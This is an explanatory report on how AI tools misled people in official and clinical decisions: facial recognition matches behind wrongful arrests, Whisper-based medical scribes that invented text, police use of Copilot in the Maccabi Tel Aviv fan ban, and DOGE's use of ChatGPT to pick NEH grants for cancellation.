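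O'Connell had good reasons to doubt the match. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lives a five-hour drive away. Dillon had told O'Connell on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the days around the incident, though this is weak evidence because a car can easily avoid the readers. A judge would surely have wanted to know all of this, but O'Connell included none of it in the application.

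According to the complaint, O'Connell also never made some simple checks. The suspect had collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through the restaurant's app, and McDonald's may have had his phone number, email address or payment details. Older footage might have shown the regular customer more clearly. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. He couldn't work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had supplied the "93% match". The sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would "probably kick" officers out of his office for offering a face search hit as probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest.

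### Why the witness agreed with the software

Police use a photo line-up to test a suspicion. They place the suspect's picture among fillers, photographs of people they know to be innocent, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. Suppose detectives suspect a man because his phone was near a robbery. If he is innocent, he is no more likely to resemble the robber than any of the five fillers, and a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six. If the witness picks him, the detectives have evidence beyond the phone's location.

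Suppose the police put a man in a line-up because a face search ranked his face, out of millions, among the closest to the robber's. The fillers resemble him in a general way, but nobody searched millions of photographs to find them. Even an honest witness who remembers the robber well will tend to choose the suspect. Her choice is based on the same resemblance that the software detected, but the police count it as a second piece of evidence.

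Other problems made the identification in Dillon's line-up less reliable. The manager had been busy on the night and had not heard everything the suspect said to the girl, and more than two months had passed since then. An officer showed the manager the photographs one at a time, then all six together, which makes it easier for a witness to pick the closest face instead of comparing each one with their memory.

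An officer who compares the two pictures by eye can make the same mistake. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how Maryland detectives did this in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail. The detectives thought she looked like a woman who had made fraudulent withdrawals from Maryland banks, but a resemblance was to be expected because a face search had produced Williams's name. Even professional facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time on simulated search tasks, according to the Dillon complaint.

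Fingerprints, phone records or proof of where someone was can expose a false match because they don't depend on what the person looks like.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in custody over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her September 2026 lawsuit, reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a facial recognition search using an image from a fake ID that the thief had used. The software returned a social media photograph of Lipps as a potential lead.

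That adds a source of error absent from Dillon's case. A face search can at best establish whose face is in the picture. If the thief had put someone else's photograph on the card, even a perfect search would have identified the wrong woman. The banks' surveillance footage showed the thief herself, and Lipps's lawyers say that the thief's build, facial features and tattoos were different from Lipps's.

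They allege that Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective who asked for the warrant, did not investigate properly first. They also claim that Fargo police knew a face search should not be the sole basis for charging or extraditing anyone, but did not train or supervise officers accordingly. Lipps's bank records eventually showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she was released on Christmas Eve 2025. By then she had lost her home and her car.

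The search was only one reason she was in jail for so long. Tennessee held her for several months while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter, and she then couldn't pay a $100,000 bond in North Dakota. But she faced both problems only because Fargo had a warrant out for her. Anyone with access to her bank records could have ruled her out before the arrest.

### "A people problem"

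Dillon originally sued the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office too, because it runs FACES. The office replied that the case showed "a people problem" and no fault in the software, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. Its agreement with Jacksonville Beach police required officers to take training before using the system. Under the agreement, results are "never 'matches'", and liability rests solely with an officer who treats one as probable cause. The amended complaint, filed in July 2026, no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

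Software companies give similar warnings. Clearview AI sells police access to a database of billions of photographs copied from social media and other websites. The ACLU of Ohio notes that Clearview's search results carry a disclaimer that they are not a reliable identification. Cleveland police nevertheless relied on a face search to get a warrant for the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert, and did not tell the judge about the search. They found evidence there, but the trial judge threw it out, and prosecutors appealed. The search may well have pointed to the right man, but the police still put the prosecution at risk.

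If Dillon's account is right, the supplier's defence is fairly strong, because O'Connell went ahead despite having a rule to follow and evidence that contradicted the match. An officer in Reno, Nevada, has accepted blame for a similar mistake. According to Biometric Update, he testified in January 2026 that he should never have arrested Jason Killinger, because a face recognition result needed corroboration and he had none.

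However, warnings and training only help if they reach the person who makes the decision. O'Connell did not run the search that produced Dillon's name. He got the name and a percentage in an email from another agency, and his accusers believe the email included no caveat. Heck didn't run the search in the Lipps case either. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture to a national email list, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her, with nothing to show that the name was a search result.

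A judge may also never see the warning. Fortune (2023) reported that Randal Quran Reid was arrested in Georgia in 2022 for crimes in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited, and spent several days in jail. The *New York Times* found that the sheriff's office behind the warrant had a contract with Clearview, but that the detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to "a credible source". A judge could not have known from that statement that a face search had been used.

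Suppliers could have foreseen this misapplication. Six of the wrongful arrests were public by the time O'Connell applied for his warrant in July 2024, and several had followed the same sequence of search, line-up and arrest. Besides printing a warning, suppliers could enforce a threshold, refuse pictures below a certain quality, or stop showing scores that look like probabilities. The training materials for FACES did warn about poor images, but according to the complaint they set no numerical minimum and left the decision to the user.

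Police would lose some good leads under such limits, since a poor-quality image may be all they have. A careless officer could also misuse the results of even an excellent search. The officer who ignores contrary evidence seems the most to blame, but a supplier that has seen the same mistake for years can't reasonably claim that a new case was unforeseeable.

### Known cases and reported successes

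In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people, most of them Black, whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested because of a false face search result. At least two more cases have come to light since, bringing the total to at least 17. Payne (2026) describes one of them in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. A supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville, whom she calls Nick, was accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. The other is the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque and is now suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky.

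Defenders of face search point to how often police use it and the crimes it has helped solve. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software, and Miami police said it had helped them solve several murders. New York's police department reported that in 2019 it handled 9,850 requests for face searches and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. The department said at the time that it knew of no case in which a match had led to a false arrest in the city. In April 2025, however, its officers arrested Trevis Williams after a face search, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they were looking for.

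Dividing 17 by a million would not give an error rate, because most searches don't lead to an arrest and a possible match is not a solved case. The 17 also include only cases that somebody discovered and made public, which can take years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. People who plead guilty, or who never learn that a face search led police to them, may not appear in any count.

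The practice behind these arrests appears to be fairly common. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it had examined had arrested people identified by face search without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Some of those people were presumably guilty, but nobody has the figures to work out how many were not.

### What Detroit changed

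Three of the known wrongful arrests happened in Detroit. Police there held Robert Williams for about 30 hours in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop. An old driving-licence photograph of him had been ninth on the face search's list of candidates. The witness who picked him from a line-up was a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video.

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face search alone, or ask for an arrest warrant based only on a search and a line-up that followed from it. They need independent evidence linking a search candidate to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. The settlement also required training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain a warrant.

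Detroit's rules are much better than an instruction to treat a face search result as a lead, because they specify that a line-up doesn't count as corroboration. The Jacksonville Beach order didn't specify whether a line-up counts. Under Detroit's rules, O'Connell could not have requested the warrant for Dillon on the evidence he presented. None of the known wrongful arrests in Detroit took place after February 2023, but there are only three, so this is weak evidence that the rules work.

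Indiana has a similar restriction in state law. At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of facial recognition. Other states allow it with limits, including probable-cause requirements, which *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) discusses.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. The detective's department, too, had a policy that treated face recognition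 only as a source of leads.

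## A general speech recogniser used for medical notes

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. It turns recorded speech into text, and people use it to caption videos, transcribe interviews and run voice assistants. Some companies have also built it into AI scribes, products that listen to a patient's visit and draft the medical note. Unlike the officers in the face search cases, a company that downloaded Whisper and put it in a clinic broke no written rules, because OpenAI had only advised against high-risk uses.

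### Why it writes sentences nobody said

Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. It converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. The first half of the neural network, the encoder, condenses the chart into a set of numbers. The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every possible next token it estimates

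P(next token | sound, text so far)

which is the probability of that token given both the recording and the words already written. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, OpenAI's paper on the model, call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model".

The text so far helps the decoder when the sound is unclear. If a patient mumbles the end of "I take it twice a day", the decoder can supply "day" because that word usually comes next. But when nobody is speaking, for instance while a doctor listens to the patient's chest, the recording gives the decoder little information, and it can still continue the text with likely words. These invented words become part of the text so far and influence the next token.

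Whisper's training data added to the problem. OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with existing transcripts that didn't always match the speech. Many transcripts included the speaker's name, for example, so early versions of Whisper inserted guessed names, which were almost always wrong. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names.

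Whisper can output a special marker when nobody is speaking, but Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone wasn't a reliable enough sign of silence. The software therefore treats a stretch of sound as silent only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1, which means that the decoder typically gave its chosen tokens a probability of less than about 37%. A stock phrase such as "thank you for watching" may get past this filter, because the decoder can give it a fairly high probability.

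Researchers have since measured how often the filter and the marker fail. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) tested Whisper on recordings that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of those recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) found a rate of 87% for the same version on a different set of sounds. These figures don't measure errors in ordinary conversation, but consultations do contain pauses, coughs and rustling paper.

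Word error rate, the usual accuracy score for speech recognition, does not distinguish invented sentences from misheard words. It is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words people said. In the tests by Radford and colleagues, it ranged from 2.7% on clear audiobook recordings to 36.4% on meetings recorded by a distant microphone, and none of the 14 English test sets consisted of medical visits. A buyer would also need to know what the errors were, because twenty misheard words scattered through a transcript count the same as one invented sentence of twenty words. A reader can often work out what a misheard word should have been, but has no reason to doubt a fluent sentence.

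### The *Careless Whisper* study

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement of invented text. The researchers sent 13,140 clips, averaging about ten seconds, to Whisper through OpenAI's API. The clips came from interviews in which 437 people in the United States talked about their lives, described pictures or retold stories such as Cinderella. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to produce speech.

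The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They had noticed that the text Whisper invented tended to change between runs, while its transcription of real speech stayed much the same. So they picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, and checked these by hand. This method misses any invented text that was the same both times, so the result is probably an undercount.

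The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something they classed as harmful. The most common type was violent or sexual content or stereotyping (19%), followed by made-up names, relationships or illnesses (13%) and false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers (8%). The researchers judged harm by what the text could do if somebody relied on it, and the study did not look for people who had been harmed. In one interview, a speaker mentioned having had a viral illness, and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist.

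Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. The gap is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). Pauses probably explain part of it, since 41% of the recording time of speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. Koenecke and colleagues expect similar problems for very old people, people with voice disorders and people speaking a second language. The first two groups are more common in clinics than in podcast studios.

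OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and the next month only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. One clip in a random sample of 250 produced a new invention. The researchers also ran the 187 clips through five rival companies' software and found no inventions, but the comparison was biased against Whisper because they had chosen clips on which it failed. Mei, Choi and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026). They ran 6,185 clips through all six services and manually checked some of the transcripts, from which they estimated Whisper's rate of invention to be at least 0.9%. Of the 56 inventions they confirmed, 53 were in clips from speakers with aphasia. They again found none in the rival products. Their transcripts date from October 2023, before OpenAI's update, but the results suggest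 that a customer could have avoided the problem at the time by choosing another supplier.

At a rate of 1.4%, about five of the 360 ten-second clips in an hour of audio would contain invented text, and a 15-minute medical visit would average slightly more than one such clip. This is only a rough guide for clinics, because it applies a rate from single clips and an old version of Whisper to long recordings and products that may filter out silence. But it helps explain why a University of Michigan researcher could find invented text in eight out of ten Whisper transcripts of public meetings.

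### From a free download to the clinic

OpenAI published Whisper under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the model, change it and sell products based on it. In its announcement, OpenAI offered Whisper as "a foundation for building useful applications" and said it handled accents, background noise and technical language well.

In *Whisper*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users, recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges users to test the model in their own setting first. It also warns that transcripts may include words nobody spoke. OpenAI knew about this flaw from the start, since it gave the same warning when it first released the model, according to The Decoder's *Whisper*. Medical transcription was also an easy use to foresee for speech-to-text software.

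An invented allergy or prescription in a medical note can affect treatment just as a wrong recommendation can, because the next doctor may choose a drug based on that note. It is arguable whether the note counts as a decision-making context, since a scribe only records what the doctor decided.

Nabla, which has offices in France and the United States, is the best-known company to have adapted Whisper for medicine. In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's transcription tool. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers, several of whom had found invented text in their own Whisper transcripts.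 The investigation is not fully independent of *Careless Whisper*, because Schellmann worked on both.

### What OpenAI could control

OpenAI supplies Whisper in two ways, and its control over customers depends on which one they use.

| | Through OpenAI's API | As a download |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Binding usage policy | Advice in the documentation |
| Corrections | OpenAI can update the model for every customer | Each user decides whether to install a new version |
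| Knowledge of uses | Requests pass through OpenAI's servers | OpenAI receives no requests |
| Response to misuse | OpenAI can cut off the customer | OpenAI cannot take the model back |

OpenAI distinguished between its API and its open model when Andrea Fox asked about the Associated Press story for *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. A spokesperson said that the company's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses on the API, while the documentation for the open model contains recommendations. Some medical products use the API, including software from Hint Health, which added it in 2023 so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations. OpenAI could in principle have looked into that use, but it could not see as much of what a company did with a downloaded copy.

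Developers downloaded one version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in one month of 2024. Whisper's flaws can also spread to other models because, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, developers have trained newer speech recognisers on its transcripts. OpenAI also trained Whisper large-v3 partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed.

Warnings can weaken when another company distributes a model. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but Microsoft advises using it in such domains "with caution" on *openai-whisper-large*, the page where it offers the open model to its cloud customers. A hospital could reasonably take OpenAI's wording to rule out medical use and Microsoft's to permit it.

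In the documentation, OpenAI argues that once a model is public, "it is impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses". That's true, but OpenAI chose to make Whisper public, and it could first have tested the model on long silences, shipped a stronger filter or written a more restrictive licence. Such a licence would have been hard to enforce against someone running a private copy, but a company selling to hospitals would probably have taken it seriously.

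Open release also let users make repairs that API customers could not have made themselves. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran and reduced large-v3's rate of invented text on their recordings from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Nabla could retrain Whisper on medical conversations because it had its own copy.

### Nabla's safeguards

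Nabla (2024) replied to the investigation two days later. It said it had more than 45,000 clinicians and 85 organisations as customers and had processed 9 million visits in two years. It didn't dispute Whisper's flaws, and said they were why it had spent three years and $5 million gathering and annotating 7,000 hours of audio from medical visits to train its own model based on Whisper. Training on the kind of speech the model would process in use directly addresses deployment-context shift. The rates in *Careless Whisper* therefore don't apply to Nabla's product, but Nabla's reply didn't include an error rate for it.

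Nabla also checks the note after drafting it. Its software splits the note into single facts, uses a language model to check each one against the transcript and the information about the patient, and keeps only the facts for which it finds proof. This should catch many errors made in turning the transcript into a note, but it helps much less if the transcript is wrong. Suppose Whisper inserts "I'm allergic to penicillin" during a pause. The note repeats the allergy, the checker finds the sentence in the transcript, and the false fact passes unless other information about the patient contradicts it.

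The clinician is then the main safeguard. Nabla reminds clinicians to review each note soon after the visit, while they remember it, and treats their edits and complaints as signs of error. It also has professional medical scribes evaluate each new version of its note-writing model. On this basis, Nabla said that hallucination "has never been reported as a significant issue". But edits reveal only the mistakes that clinicians notice. If doctors trust the product more and read its notes less carefully, they'll make fewer edits, and the product will seem to have improved.

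### The missing recordings

A recording would show whether a patient mentioned penicillin, but Nabla told the Associated Press that it erased the audio for "data safety reasons". In its reply, the company said that clinicians can choose to store the audio of a visit if their employer allows it and the patient consents, but that storing all audio by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved.

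Recording medical appointments raises privacy concerns. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the Associated Press that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. A large archive of such recordings would also be an attractive target for hackers.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected to deleting the audio because "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Without the audio, a doctor who is unsure about a line in last month's note can check it only against the transcript, which may contain the same error. If a patient disputes the note, neither the patient nor the doctor can prove what was said. Outside researchers can't measure how often transcripts of real visits contain invented text. The recordings that clinicians opt to keep don't solve this, because those clinicians and patients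 may not be typical. A random sample of visits, recorded with consent and kept for a few weeks, would give a much better estimate with less loss of privacy.

### How well AI scribes work

Text invented by Whisper is only one source of error in medical notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review, explains that transcription means reproducing what people said, while writing a note means judging what matters and what to leave out. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives an example from Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In a mock visit, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then settled on a wrist brace. One scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint, an error that a perfect transcript would not have prevented.

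Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had drafted under 18 set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations and that 44% of these were significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination and an 18% chance of containing a significant one. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%, and omissions are harder to catch because the doctor has to remember what was left out.

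*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which is an easy error to spot. The scribe also once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described their cancer history, and a hurried reader could easily accept that. In an outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including false medications and allergies. The share of faulty notes could be far lower, because the survey counted staff who had ever noticed a hallucination.

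Clinicians still like scribes. The most relevant evidence is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, because it tested Nabla's product. The trial assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to doctors without a scribe, while DAX made no clear difference. Doctors with either scribe reported somewhat less stress and exhaustion. They used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, and said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies.

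In a second randomised trial, described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, AI scribes saved clinicians 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day without making their notes worse. The wider evidence is less solid. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the studies differed widely and most were of low quality.

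These benefits depend partly on how much checking clinicians do. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before filing it. Careful checking reduces the time saved, and a clinic that uses the saved time to see more patients leaves clinicians less time to check.

### Regulators and the search for injuries

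Regulators have so far done little about scribes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found such errors in scribes' output. Regulators treated none of the 27 scribes in use as a medical device. A likely reason is that device rules depend heavily on a product's intended purpose, and a vendor can present a scribe as a typing tool that takes no part in diagnosis or treatment. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records, but that case was about whether the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy.

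Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, conclude that nobody yet knows whether these products are safe, because researchers have mostly measured time and note quality and have rarely tracked patient outcomes. The Los Angeles trial recorded one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits where doctors used a scribe. This is evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but two months at one medical centre is too little to rule out rare or delayed injuries.

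The reports on Whisper show a risk, but none traces an injury to it. Burke and Schellmann name no injured patient, and Koenecke and colleagues studied interviews, not medical visits. Such an injury would be hard to trace. A false penicillin allergy in a patient's record might have no effect for years, until another hospital gives the patient a less effective antibiotic because of it. The doctors there would see an ordinary entry, with no sign that software had written it and probably no recording to check it against.

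## Chat assistants used in two official decisions

A chat assistant is a general-purpose model that people use by typing questions or instructions, and some assistants search the web before they answer. A company that sells an AI scribe can test it on medical notes first, but an official who opens a chat assistant at work may be the first person to try it on a given task. In 2025 a British police force used Microsoft's Copilot to research football supporters, whom a safety committee barred from a match. The same year, American officials used OpenAI's ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. In each case, the person who publicly answered for the decision did not know at first that anyone had used AI.

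### A match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. English councils issue safety certificates for sports grounds, with advice from safety advisory groups that include the police. On 16 October, Birmingham's group decided that no Maccabi supporters should attend, and its chair advised Aston Villa to cut the visitors' ticket allocation to zero.

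West Midlands Police had the most influence on the group. The force had first planned to admit the visiting fans, but changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Two official reviews have since traced what the force told the group. One is a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and the other is a report by MPs, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026).

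| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the group | Errors that reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | One, about the burning of Palestinian flags |
| 10 October | Letter from the commander in charge | Several about Amsterdam, with some of the material from an AI search |
| 16 October | Oral briefing, after which the group chose the ban | None of the letter's errors |
| 24 October | Written report for a fresh review of the ban | The false match, errors from the letter and new ones |

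Officers stated in the written report that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. The two clubs have never played each other. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, according to Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report That Led to Ban*.

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the same report. Officers wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 police. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that the 5,000 figure referred to an Israeli match in Paris. Officers also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person who went into the water, a Maccabi supporter who had apparently been thrown into a canal. The claim of "serious assaults" on Muslim taxi drivers came from a single report of an assault on one driver.

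### How much the false match mattered

The false match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. It could have affected the group's decision to keep the ban, but probably not by much. The sentence Cooke quotes mentions no trouble at the supposed match. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that the match was "one element in a document that was eight or nine pages long", according to The Jewish Chronicle.

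The information Copilot supplied about Amsterdam may have mattered more. The force's view of the disorder there was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about the disorder came from a Copilot query, though it doesn't identify exactly which ones. It also found that AI-sourced material was already in the letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The police did not repeat the letter's errors aloud on 16 October, but Cooke reasons that commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

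People made errors too. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption". The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email, so nobody can check what he heard. By 8 October the force had already written to the group recommending that it review whether away supporters should attend.

The police also had good reasons to expect trouble. They had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and they remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. But the intelligence about weapons concerned a threat to the visiting fans, while the force's case for the ban focused on the trouble those fans might cause. Both reviews concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, giving too much weight to evidence for what they already believed.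 Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the ban, although the committee could not rule out political pressure.

The force might well have recommended a ban without Copilot. The assistant seems to have added convincing detail to an opinion that commanders already held, and people are less likely to check details that support a conclusion they like. The usual checks were also missing. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but some of the material in the written report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report.

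### From denial to admission

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the false match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced the match. On 6 January, he told them the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. He told Cooke's inspectors much the same, but another interviewee told them someone had used Copilot and the match was "an AI hallucination".

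On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. He said he had learned about Copilot the previous Friday, three days after his second appearance. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, because nobody had told him in time. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out after MPs had raised AI with him a month earlier.

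The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said on 14 January that she had no confidence in Guildford (UnHerd, 2026). He retired two days later, and his successor apologised on the force's behalf (Morris, 2026). The force also suspended its use of the tool, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), though an AI system wrote that page's summary.

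The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. In an August update, IOPC (2026) set out an allegation that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It described the report of 24 October as the basis for the ban, but that report can only have been the basis for the decision to keep the ban.

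### Why Microsoft could not reproduce the error

Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not reproduce the false match and had asked the police for more information. Its spokesperson added that Copilot combines material from several web pages into one answer, links to its sources and encourages users to review them.

That description suggests one way the error could have happened. An assistant that searches the web turns the question into search terms, retrieves pages and writes an answer from them. It can take a club from one page and a date from another, and join them in a sentence that no page supports. West Ham did play on 9 November 2023, which fits this explanation. But nobody has published the query or Copilot's reply, so this explanation is a guess.

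A failure to reproduce the error is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, much as Whisper's invented sentences changed from one run to the next. Search results also change, and companies update their models. Even if Microsoft had run the exact query 100 times without an error, under the same conditions as in October, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. A fault that occurs 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 tries (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Microsoft was still asking the police for details, so it probably didn't have the exact query.

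The best evidence for the hallucination comes from the police force. An employee told inspectors about the search, and the chief constable confirmed it, though this was against his own interest. A saved copy of the conversation would have been conclusive.

### A yes-or-no question about each grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that Congress created in 1965 to fund research and education in subjects such as history and literature. It normally chooses projects slowly. Panels of scholars review each proposal, staff make recommendations, a council made up of the chair and 26 private citizens considers them, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of grants being cancelled, and in those cases the recipients had broken the terms.

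In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, found that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up in January 2025, had actually made the decisions (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

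Trump had ordered agencies to end support for subjects including "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff went through grants awarded under President Biden and rated each grant's connection to those subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities research before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

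Fox next turned to grants that the staff had rated as not applicable. He pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, counts 1,162 descriptions in the spreadsheet of answers. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he was unsure how it understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

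McMahon gives several examples of what ChatGPT classified as DEI:

- A history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT's explanation summarised the project and ended with the tag "#DEI".
- A project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. The explanation linked it to Jewish thought.
- A study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs.
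- A book about American women in Paris from the 1890s to 1968.
- A project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which according to the explanation would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Fox added the answers to the lists of grants for cancellation, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationale made clear that they had no connection to DEI, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

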